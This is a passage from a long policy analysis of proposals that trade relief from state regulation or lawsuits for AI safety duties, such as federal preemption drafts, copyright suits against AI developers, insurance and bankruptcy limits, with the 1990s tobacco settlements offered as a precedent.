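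In return, for three years no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft exempts laws of general application and laws on what happens once a model is in use. It also preserves "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", so people could still bring ordinary negligence suits. The draft would thus relieve developers of some state regulation, whereas Ball's certification scheme and Illinois SB 3444 would give them relief from victims' claims.

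That protection for victims has limits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a negligence suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though a clause preserved common-law liability. An AI developer could try the same argument once the federal center had written detailed rules. New liability statutes are also less secure than common-law claims. Rhode Island's bill on AI agents is neither common law nor a generally applicable law. It might still apply to models already on the market, but a court could block it for a model that escaped during testing.

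The draft grants only auditors immunity from most tort claims. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its licensed auditor only for death or serious injury that resulted from willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A utility that lost $2 billion of equipment could not sue the auditor at all, however careless the audit was. Some protection may be necessary, because a single disaster could bankrupt any audit firm. A cap on damages would have provided that protection while keeping auditors liable for careless work.

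Immunity matters more because an auditor may depend on the developer for its fees. Bullock fears that auditors under the Illinois law will compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that pay them, and that only the possibility of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring a lenient auditor. The June draft would instead rely on licensing. The federal center would set conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke licenses, much as the commission in Ball's proposal could discipline private regulators.

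The timing favors developers. The audit requirement and the preemption would both expire after three years. But the first audit might not happen until the end of the first year, so states would give up their own rules for three years in exchange for about two years of audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, has asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

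### Whether the preemption costs too much

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

He values the duties mainly because a federal agency could write rules to make them meaningful. California requires developers to publish a safety framework, but xAI complies with a brief, general one, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality. The department would also gain expertise that the government will need if AI becomes much more dangerous, and that it can't build in a few months.

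He objects to how many state laws the draft would displace. He expects courts to look at a law's effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, and federal law barred states from doing that. A state law on chatbots for children could fail in the same way if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its models.

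Bullock is almost certain that the draft would displace California's law on disclosing training data and parts of a Texas law that ban building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about child safety laws such as Idaho's.

He gives even more weight to laws that states have not yet written. As AI becomes more capable, states will probably want stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the draft would forbid many of them. Because Congress so rarely passes AI laws, he also worries that the rules of 2026 could remain in place indefinitely. The three-year limit partly addresses this worry, because if Congress did nothing, the preemption would lapse and states could legislate again. But the federal audits would lapse too, and three years is a long time to wait for a new safety rule in AI.

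The sponsors' first answer was that state safety laws would become federal ones and work better. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and stressed that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. ARI president Brad Carson replied that the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. Letting attorneys general enforce federal rules doesn't answer this objection, because they couldn't add a rule that Congress had left out.

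The sponsors' second response was to change the bill. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, limits preemption to the catastrophic risks it covers and would leave states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Obernolte still defended a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Bullock still saw flaws in the bill but now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They’re Saying*).

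The revision addresses much of his criticism, but it helps least with the largest dangers. A state that wanted stricter tests for biological weapons than the federal rules required still could not impose them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the Commerce Department uses its powers, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

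### Other federal proposals

Three other proposals from 2026 offer developers different terms.

| | What developers gain | What they owe | Ordinary tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House framework (March)** | No state regulation of AI development; no state penalties for misuse by others; no new federal AI regulator | Mainly protections for children | General laws survive; suits over misuse are in doubt |
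| **House draft (June)** | Three years without state laws on model development | Published safety methods, incident reports and regular audits | Explicitly preserved, subject to conflicts with federal rules |
| **Senate draft (September)** | No state enforcement of laws on certain severe risks; a right to challenge blocked releases in court | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Unsettled, as negotiators had published no text |
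| **Anthropic's draft (October)** | Only a federal judge could stop a model, and only over very large risks | Regular assessments by independent evaluators | No limit reported |

The White House framework is the most generous to developers. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. The second protection resembles the one against misuse claims in Ball's proposal, but developers wouldn't need a certificate to get it. The word "penalize" fits fines better than compensation, so a victim might still be able to sue. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection. Most of the duties proposed in the framework concern children.

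An attempt to preempt state AI laws with few duties attached has already failed once in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill.

The Senate negotiators went furthest toward setting duties by legislation. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government would be able to block unsafe models and that developers could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to do it.

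A federal duty of care could help accident victims, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. It could also hurt them if Congress worded it to replace developers' duties under state law.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before it could stop a model. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a severe danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

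Suppose the court took three months to decide. If the Senate plan let the government block a release before the court ruled, the model would stay off the market for those three months. Under Anthropic's plan, the developer could release it in the meantime unless the judge issued a temporary order. Anthropic's draft would also stop every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would have protected the company from an order like the one against Fable 5.

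The new Congress could revive any of these proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto and hopes this will lead to lighter rules. President Trump has asked for preemption, so he would probably veto a bill that added strict duties and left every state law in place. Without a two-thirds majority in both chambers, supporters of those duties will have to give up some state authority to get his signature.

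## Whether the exposure is large enough, and who can release it

The claims that developers face today are probably large enough to make them accept testing, audits and disclosure, but not long delays to their models. The largest copyright settlement so far, over books that Anthropic copied from pirate libraries, contained no AI safety terms because the claims belonged to authors and publishers. In September 2026 the federal government intervened in a similar case on OpenAI's side, apparently without asking for anything in return.

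### What a developer will give up to end a lawsuit

A developer gains from settling if the terms cost it less than the lawsuit would. It should accept terms that cost *C* when

*C* < *p* × *D* + *L* + *V*

where *p* is the probability that it loses, *D* is the damages it would then owe, *L* is the legal costs it saves and *V* is what it would pay for certainty.

Suppose a state sues for $4 billion and has a one-in-four chance of winning. The expected damages are $1 billion. If the developer would also save $100 million in legal costs and would pay $200 million to be certain of the outcome, it should accept terms costing up to $1.3 billion. The state could take all of that in cash, or take $800 million in cash and $500 million worth of safety testing. The developer doesn't care about the split, but each dollar spent on testing leaves the state with a dollar less in cash.

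Certainty can be worth a lot to a company that might lose more than it can afford. A defendant that loses at trial usually has to post a bond for the full award to delay payment while it appeals. But *V* can be negative, because a company that settles may attract more lawsuits.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best test of this arithmetic. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which permits some copying without a license. He did not extend that protection to the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept. A month later he let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, and Anthropic settled before a jury could set the damages.

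The *Bartz* settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, or roughly $1.5 billion. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The table applies those rates to *Bartz* and to a second lawsuit, filed against Anthropic by music publishers in January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that the publishers want more than $3 billion for over 20,000 songs, which is about the $150,000 maximum per song.

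| | At $750 per work | At $3,000 per work | At $150,000 per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Bartz* (482,460 books)** | $362 million | $1.4 billion | $72 billion |
| **Music publishers' second suit (20,000 songs)** | $15 million | $60 million | $3 billion |

The *Bartz* settlement could be worthwhile for Anthropic even if it expected an award far below the maximum. If it thought it had a 90% chance of losing, settling was better than going to trial as long as it expected the average award after a loss to exceed about $3,300 per work, or about 2% of the maximum. That is before counting the legal costs it avoided and the certainty it gained. Judges often cut enormous statutory awards, so the $72 billion figure exaggerates the danger. But when Anthropic was deciding whether to settle, the number of eligible books was still uncertain and might have been several million.

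The same claim would be much less threatening today. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so the maximum award of $72 billion would have exceeded the value of the whole company. By mid-2026 they valued it at $965 billion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing Anthropic made in October before selling shares to the public, the company had about $131 billion on hand. It could now survive paying the maximum award, although it would lose more than half its cash. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November the company said it planned to raise around $61 billion from the share sale (Law360, *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*).

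A government therefore has more leverage over a young developer than over an established one, at least when the claim concerns something the company has already done. Claims over harm to users may keep up better with the company's growth, because they increase with the number of users.

#### What claims of this size could buy

If outside audits of a frontier developer cost $50 million a year, ten years of them would cost $500 million, far less than a claim worth $1.5 billion to the developer. But if a new model would bring in a fifth of Anthropic's $16.8 billion quarterly revenue, holding it back for three months would cost about $3.4 billion, and more if customers left for a competitor. The developer would rather pay the $1.5 billion than accept that delay.

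State lawsuits may be worth more than *Bartz*. Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion, and a similar liability for OpenAI could in principle cover the cost of several delays. But nobody yet knows how much the states could win from OpenAI, and state officials will want money as well as safety commitments.

### Why the settlement contained no AI safety terms

The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Authors gave up only claims over the company's past conduct, and they can still sue over text that Claude produces. But the settlement doesn't affect how Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities or when it releases them.

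Copyright owners held the claims against Anthropic, and their lawyers had to act in their interests. A judge can approve a class settlement only if it is fair, reasonable and adequate for the members of the class. If Anthropic had agreed to $200 million worth of safety testing and paid $200 million less in cash, the owners of each work would have received about $415 less to fund a benefit for everyone else. Some authors might have liked that trade, but their lawyers had no good reason to propose it, and a judge might well have rejected it. The judge, who gave final approval in July 2026, could reject the settlement but could not add terms to it.

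Anthropic may have been willing to give up much more than it did. If it expected a 90% chance of losing and an average award of $10,000 per work, ending the case was worth about $4.3 billion to it, or $2.8 billion more than it paid. A claimant that cared about AI safety could have asked for some of that $2.8 billion in the form of audits and testing. The authors could have asked for it in money instead, and they would have had the better claim to it.

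### Copyright rulings so far

The value of the remaining copyright claims depends on questions that no American appeals court had settled by mid-2026. In a review from July, Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* counted three American rulings on whether training is fair use, all by trial judges:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the developer lost. It had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries of legal points, and the tool was not generative AI.
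- In *Bartz*, Anthropic won on training but not on its library of pirated books.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors presented no evidence that its models would flood the market with competing books.

The judges in the last two cases disagreed about that final point. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, called this an "inapt analogy" because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works. He suggested that authors with better evidence could win. He also treated piracy as less decisive than Alsup did, so another developer with a pirated library might not face the same liability as Anthropic.

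No court in the United States or Europe had yet ruled on training with text collected from the open web, one of the main sources of training data. European law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining, but courts disagree about how owners must do so. A Munich court has held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that the legal exception for data mining did not cover the memorization.

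The *New York Times* case against OpenAI could resolve more. The judge has dismissed some claims, as OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* points out, but the central question about training was still open this fall. The *Times* wants the judge to follow precedents from the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York instead of the recent trial court rulings in California, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

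Developers are also telling investors about the risk. In its October filing, Anthropic argued that both acquiring and using its training data were fair use, but warned that it could be liable on a new legal issue (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

This uncertainty gives a government a limited time to bargain. Suppose a developer faces $50 billion in copyright damages and thinks it has a 20% chance of losing. Protection from those claims is worth at least $10 billion to it. If an appeals court then rules that training is fair use, the protection is worth almost nothing. A ruling for the copyright holders would make it worth far more, but to grant it, Congress would have to take away a right that the courts had just confirmed.

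### What a government can do about other people's claims

A legislature can change the claims themselves. Congress could, for example, limit statutory damages to $750 per work for developers that meet a safety standard. On a claim the size of *Bartz*, that would cut the maximum damages from $72 billion to $362 million. Congress could offer few other incentives as strong, and the limit would not reduce what a developer owed for a future accident.

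But the limit would be unfair to authors, who would give up compensation to pay for safety measures that benefit the public. If Congress applied it to existing lawsuits, authors could argue that the government had taken their property without paying for it. They might lose, since appeals courts upheld a 2005 law in which Congress ordered courts to dismiss many pending suits against gun makers.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House argued against legislation of this kind. It said that training on copyrighted material is lawful and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, objects that the country could end up with the equivalent of an exemption for AI training without Congress debating its price or conditions. Shimel runs a publishing company and wants AI developers to pay for its content, but the objection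 doesn't depend on one's view of copyright. A court that finds training to be fair use can't require the developer to test for biological weapons in return. The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, two bills Shimel describes, would help authors find out whether developers used their works, but neither offers developers protection in exchange for anything.

A government can also force copyright owners to license their works. *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, urges President Trump to do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under the proposal, a single tribunal would set reasonable terms for training licenses. The post argues that combining statutory damages with class actions lets plaintiffs demand trillions of dollars, far more than the copied works are worth, and that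 the lawsuits could last a decade while China moves ahead.

The post doesn't propose any safety conditions, but they would be easy to add. The government could offer the license only to developers that accepted outside testing, while other developers would have to negotiate with authors or risk a lawsuit. Authors would at least receive a fee, so this would be fairer to them than a limit on damages. It is less clear that the act gives the president this power, and copyright owners would certainly challenge it.

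Another federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, already allows something similar for work done for the government. If a company infringes a copyright while acting for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States, and only for compensation. The government could make its consent depend on safety terms. But taxpayers would then pay the copyright owners, and the law fits a model built for the military much better than one a company trains for the general public.

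### The Justice Department's filing for OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department used a weaker tool, a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view of a private lawsuit. It filed the statement in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, including the *Times* case. According to Shimel, who cites Reuters, the federal government had never before taken a position on training in a major AI copyright case.

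The text, in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), separates three stages: collecting works, training a model on them, and producing answers. The department took a position mainly on the second. It argued that:

- training is highly "transformative", because a developer copies articles to build a model, whereas people read them for information or entertainment;
- competition from AI counts against fair use only if the model's output is substantially similar to the original work;
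- paying for licenses would favor the largest technology companies and old media organizations;
- making training harder would threaten national security and help foreign competitors.

The department argued that, by Chhabria's reasoning, Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway money every time she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked. The comparison doesn't address Chhabria's concern about scale, since Didion could not write thousands of books a day.

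The department did not ask OpenAI for safety tests, access to models, payment to authors or anything else, either in explaining the government's interest or in its conclusion. It said in a footnote that it was not claiming that the government had authorized OpenAI's copying under § 1498, so it did not offer to take on OpenAI's liability or set conditions that way. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Their account mentions no side agreement with OpenAI.

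Judges don't have to follow such a statement, but they may find it persuasive. If it reduced OpenAI's chance of losing a $20 billion claim by five percentage points, it was worth $1 billion to the company. The statement also reduced the safety commitments Congress could get in exchange for a safe harbor from copyright claims, because a developer that expects to win will concede less for protection.

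The department has a reasonable defense. If training is fair use, OpenAI was entitled to that ruling and the government had nothing to trade. The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the department mostly got the law right. Trading its support for concessions would also have been a mistake, because a judge would then have little reason to trust its legal opinion. The better criticism is that the White House discouraged Congress from setting terms for training and then helped a developer win without such terms.

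The filing would also help some defendants less than others. Anthropic had already won on training when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about how it had obtained the books. The department treated obtaining the books as a separate stage from training.

### Insurance for AI claims

A developer with good insurance has less reason to accept safety terms, because its insurer may pay the damages if it loses the case but won't normally compensate it for releasing a model three months late. An uninsured developer bears both losses itself, so it should be more willing to offer testing or delay in place of cash.

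Developers can't get as much insurance as they want. In Tufts Now, Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, describes a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy enough coverage for the lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for the *Bartz* settlement. Insurers have little data on past losses and worry that future ones could be enormous. Some have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. Others have started selling AI-specific policies, but most are narrow and many cover risks that older policies already included.

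Wolff compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, which became more useful as insurers gathered data on attacks. The comparison is less encouraging for catastrophes, because insurers can't wait for several to happen before learning how to price them. Anthropic warned in its October filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

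For claims of a few billion dollars, the lack of insurance should help a government that wants safety terms, because the developer would have to pay them itself. It matters less for a trillion-dollar claim, which no developer could pay anyway.

### Bankruptcy and the limits of a release

A developer that owes more than it can pay may end up in bankruptcy, where one judge deals with all its creditors and a plan can bind even those who voted against it. These features could help the parties reach a comprehensive bargain, but the Supreme Court restricted such bargains in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024).

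Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin and filed for bankruptcy after thousands of lawsuits. The Sackler family, which owned the company, did not file for bankruptcy but offered to pay up to $6 billion in return for an order ending opioid claims against the family, including those of victims who had not agreed. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that bankruptcy law does not let a judge end claims against someone who isn't bankrupt without the claimants' consent. The dissenting justices warned that victims would get less money without such orders.

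The same rule would apply after an AI disaster. Suppose a developer with $20 billion goes bankrupt owing victims $200 billion. Its largest investor offers another $10 billion and promises that the reorganized company will accept a permanent monitor, but only if nobody can sue the investor. The attorneys general and most of the victims might want to accept. The judge still could not impose the deal on victims who refused, and the investor might withdraw if enough of them did.

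*Purdue* does not bar other kinds of release. A bankrupt company that reorganizes can still escape many of its own debts, and states and victims can still agree to give up their own claims. In November 2025, a judge approved a new Purdue plan based on consent. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion, and people who decline the deal can still sue them. Congress could also allow broader releases, as it did for asbestos bankruptcies in 1994.

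Bankruptcy can also undo safety measures that a company adopted voluntarily. Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, celebrities and therapists, had restricted minors' use of some features before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Several states were already investigating it after a family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their child's suicidal thoughts. Forty attorneys general warned that a buyer could drop the restrictions, which they also called incomplete and easy for users to get around. They reserved the right to challenge any sale, the Illinois Attorney General said. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported.

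In early December a buyer won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The company announced that the service will keep running and that the buyer will receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

Excluding minors' data meets one of the states' main concerns, although it isn't clear how much their objections contributed to the exclusion. The exclusion does not by itself stop the buyer from letting minors open new accounts. The court could still attach conditions when it approves the sale, and the states can sue the new owner if it breaks consumer protection law.

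The threat of damages gave the states little leverage by this stage. A company worth $32 million can't pay a large award, and a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take over the business free of most old claims. The states' leverage came mainly from their ability to oppose the sale. Their position would have been stronger if Character.AI had agreed to its restrictions in a consent decree that also bound any future owner, because they could then have asked the bankruptcy judge to make the buyer accept an existing order.

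## Whether the conditions change an industry: the tobacco settlements

The tobacco settlements of the 1990s are the largest American attempt to trade relief from lawsuits for changes in how an industry behaves. In June 1997 the cigarette companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion and accept federal regulation if Congress limited the lawsuits against them. The deal failed in Congress a year later, and the companies signed a narrower agreement with 46 states in November 1998. Far fewer teenagers smoke today, but higher prices probably did more to start that decline than the limits on advertising, which the companies partly evaded. The states also came to depend on the companies' payments.

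### The 1997 proposal

Smokers brought more than 800 claims against cigarette makers between the mid-1950s and 1994. The companies usually won, partly by arguing that smokers were responsible for their own choices, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). That argument worked less well against states, because they were not responsible for smokers' choices but had to pay for treating them under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. By mid-1997 about 40 state attorneys general had sued.

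The companies and a group of attorneys general then negotiated a national deal, whose terms appear in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997). The industry would have had to:

- pay $10 billion at once and annual sums that rose to $15 billion, for a total of $368.5 billion over 25 years;
- let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes, including their nicotine content;
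- stop all outdoor advertising and drop figures such as Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man;
- disclose its internal research on health, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation;
- pay a surcharge unless underage smoking fell by 30% within five years, 50% within seven and 60% within ten.

The surcharge would have tied payments to targets for underage smoking, which the FDA would have checked each year against a University of Michigan survey of high school students. If the industry missed a target, it would have owed roughly the lifetime profit it could expect from the underage smokers above that target. Companies could have chosen their own methods, but publishing a policy would not have been enough to meet the target.

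The term also had weaknesses. The surcharge could not exceed $2 billion a year for cigarettes, and companies could recover up to 75% of it by proving that they had followed the rules and taken all reasonable steps. The FDA would have charged the industry as a whole, so a company that stopped selling to teenagers might still have paid for its rivals' failure.

In return, the legislation would have ended the states' lawsuits and all class actions, and barred new ones. Smokers could still have sued individually, but could not have won punitive damages for anything the companies had done before the law took effect. The industry would have paid no more than a third of its base payment in judgments and settlements each year, or about $5 billion once the base payment reached $15 billion. Any excess would have rolled over to later years.

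A less visible term would have weakened deterrence more. It would have let a company that lost a lawsuit subtract 80% of the award from its annual payment. If a smoker won $10 million, the company would have been only $2 million worse off, and the other $8 million would have come out of money for public health and similar uses. Because the credit also covered future conduct, it would have removed 80% of the company's financial reason to prevent further injuries, apart from the surcharge and whatever the FDA required.

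#### How the deal died in Congress

The attorneys general could not put this bargain into effect themselves. Only Congress could give the FDA power over tobacco or take away the claims of people who hadn't signed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019) explains.

Congress treated the parts of the proposal separately. In 1998 a Senate committee voted 19 to 1 to approve a bill from the Arizona Republican John McCain that raised the companies' costs by at least $150 billion and left out the limits on liability they wanted. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* reports that the companies then withdrew their support. In May the full Senate voted 61 to 37 to keep under consideration an amendment removing the liability protection that remained in the bill. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* described the vote as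 a major setback.

The industry campaigned against the bill, spending $40 million, according to a complaint published by the FEC (1998), the federal elections regulator. On 17 June supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and a second vote sent the bill back to committee. Democrats blamed tobacco money. Republicans such as Phil Gramm replied that blue-collar smokers would have paid for a huge expansion of government, California Healthline reported. The Congressional Research Service put the cost to smokers at an average of 62 cents a pack under the 1997 deal and at least $1.10 under the committee's bill.

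An AI bargain that needs a statute could fail the same way. If developers and attorneys general agreed on strict testing in return for preemption, Congress could keep the testing and drop the preemption. The developers would then have strong reason to oppose the bill they had helped write.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

Five months after the Senate vote, the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They agreed to pay about $206 billion through 2025, and the payments continue indefinitely after that. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. The agreement was a contract, so it needed approval from a court in each state but not from Congress.

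| | **1997 proposal** | **1998 agreement** |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments over about 25 years** | $368.5 billion | $206 billion |
| **Private lawsuits** | No class actions; a cap on annual payouts | Unaffected |
| **FDA regulation** | Yes | No |
| **Penalty if youth smoking stayed high** | Up to $2 billion a year for cigarettes | None |
| **Magazine advertising** | Mostly black text on white | Allowed, but not if it targeted young people |
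| **Vending machines** | Banned | Allowed |

According to the text in R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), the states gave up nearly every civil claim connected with tobacco for past conduct. For future conduct, they gave up only claims for money over people's use of ordinary tobacco products, such as the cost of treating someone who started smoking in 2005, and could still ask a court to stop misconduct. Individual smokers, class-action plaintiffs, unions and private insurers kept all their claims.

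The states gave up uncertain claims for future health costs in exchange for payments that rise and fall with the number of cigarettes the companies sell, much like a sales tax. Although the companies no longer face those claims, the payments give them a reason to raise prices, and so to sell less, but not to make cigarettes less harmful, because they pay the same for a safer one.

#### The terms on conduct

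The companies agreed not to target anyone under 18 in their marketing. More specific terms banned cartoons, billboards, advertisements on public transport, branded clothing and payments for showing cigarettes in films. Each company could sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name, but not concerts or team sports.

Other terms dealt with the industry's influence on research and politics. The companies had to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They could form new trade associations only if the staff and lawyers were independent of member companies. They also promised not to suppress health research or oppose certain state bills on youth access to tobacco, though they could still oppose taxes. A state that asked an AI developer for a similar promise about lobbying might now face a challenge under the Supreme Court's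 *Vullo* ruling, even if the developer agreed.

The four companies had to publish online the documents they had produced in lawsuits, and keep adding new ones until June 2010. They could withhold trade secrets and confidential communications with lawyers. They also paid for a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, which received $250 million over ten years for research and $1.45 billion over five years for anti-smoking campaigns.

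Each state enforces the terms in its own courts. A state that suspects a company of breaching the agreement must normally give 30 days' notice before asking a court to order compliance. If the company disobeys the order, the court can fine it. Each state also has a consent decree containing many of the same terms, and a court can penalize a breach of the decree without first issuing such an order. The courts can't punish individual executives under either the agreement or the decree.

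The agreement has lasted, and *Master Settlement Agreement Overview 2024* (Wilson, 2024), a presentation from Connecticut's attorney general's office, calls it a contract "in perpetuity". But the states' special right to inspect company records and interview employees expired seven years after each court's approval became final, so they must now enforce the companies' permanent duties with ordinary investigative powers.

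### Prices and smoking

On the day of the signing, the major companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack to cover their payments, according to *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement (1998)*, a report for Congress (Redhead, 1999). That was about 15% of the average retail price a year later. Analysts expected people to smoke 8–10% fewer cigarettes as a result. Public health officials had wanted an increase of $1.50, which they considered the best single way to reduce youth smoking.

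Youth smoking rose from 28% in 1991 to 35% in 1995, before the settlements. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Ellison Continues Pursuing Owed Tobacco Settlement Money* reports that smoking among high school students then fell from over 35% in 1997 to 1.7% in 2024.

The agreement doesn't account for all of the decline in smoking. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* points out that federal and state tobacco taxes also went up, and that other tobacco policies followed the settlement. Simply comparing smoking before and after 1998 therefore can't show how much any one measure achieved.

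The price increase may well have done more to reduce smoking in the first few years than the conduct terms did, because it was immediate and reached every smoker, while the companies could move their advertising elsewhere. Redhead reports that experts at the time expected the public health terms to do little by themselves to reduce youth smoking. Viscusi complains that a large settlement works like a tax, but in this case that may have been its main benefit. A legislature could have achieved the same benefit by passing a tax, without releasing the companies from any legal claims.

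The companies later offset some of the price increase with discounts. In 2012 they spent $7.82 billion on these, or 85% of their marketing budget, according to *Assessing the Relationship between Retail Store Tobacco Advertising and Local Tobacco Control*. Discounts matter most to teenagers and people on low incomes, who are the most likely to quit or never start when prices rise.

#### Films and anti-smoking campaigns

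The ban on paid placement in films offers a cleaner test of a conduct term, because the price of cigarettes has no obvious effect on whether films show smoking. *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies* (Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,134 popular films, most released between 1988 and 2011. It found no trend in smoking on screen before the agreement. In 1999, 79% of the films contained smoking. The proportion then declined, and smoking scenes became much shorter. Public attitudes were also changing, so the ban may not explain the whole decline, but the timing suggests that it helped.

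Anti-smoking advertising also seems to have worked while it was funded. The best-known campaign, "truth", began in Florida, which had its own settlement, and the new foundation later ran a national version. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys taken during Florida's campaign, from 1998 to 2001, with surveys in 2004 and 2006. Each survey covered about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. Smoking fell during the campaign and was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or older.

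The study had no comparison state, so something else could have caused the reversal. Even so, it suggests a few years of funding may not produce a permanent change. The large payments that funded the foundation's national campaign were due to end in 2003, though the industry's payments to the states had no end date.

### How the companies adapted their advertising

The agreement banned billboards, but it banned magazine advertisements only if they targeted young people. It didn't specify how many teenage readers a magazine could have before an advertisement in it counted as targeting them.

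King and Siegel studied magazine advertising for 15 cigarette brands between 1995 and 2000. Two years after the agreement, ads for 11 of those brands still reached more than two-thirds of young people, according to testimony before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Spending on ads for the brands most popular with young people, in magazines that many of them read, rose slightly from $56.4 million in 1995 to $59.6 million in 2000, according to ABC News' *Study*. An effective ban should have reduced that spending sharply.

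University of Chicago researchers also found that all three major companies directed more of their magazine advertising at young people after 1998 by exploiting differences between the ban and the government's definition of a youth magazine. UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002) reports that the researchers recommended banning cigarette advertisements from all magazines.

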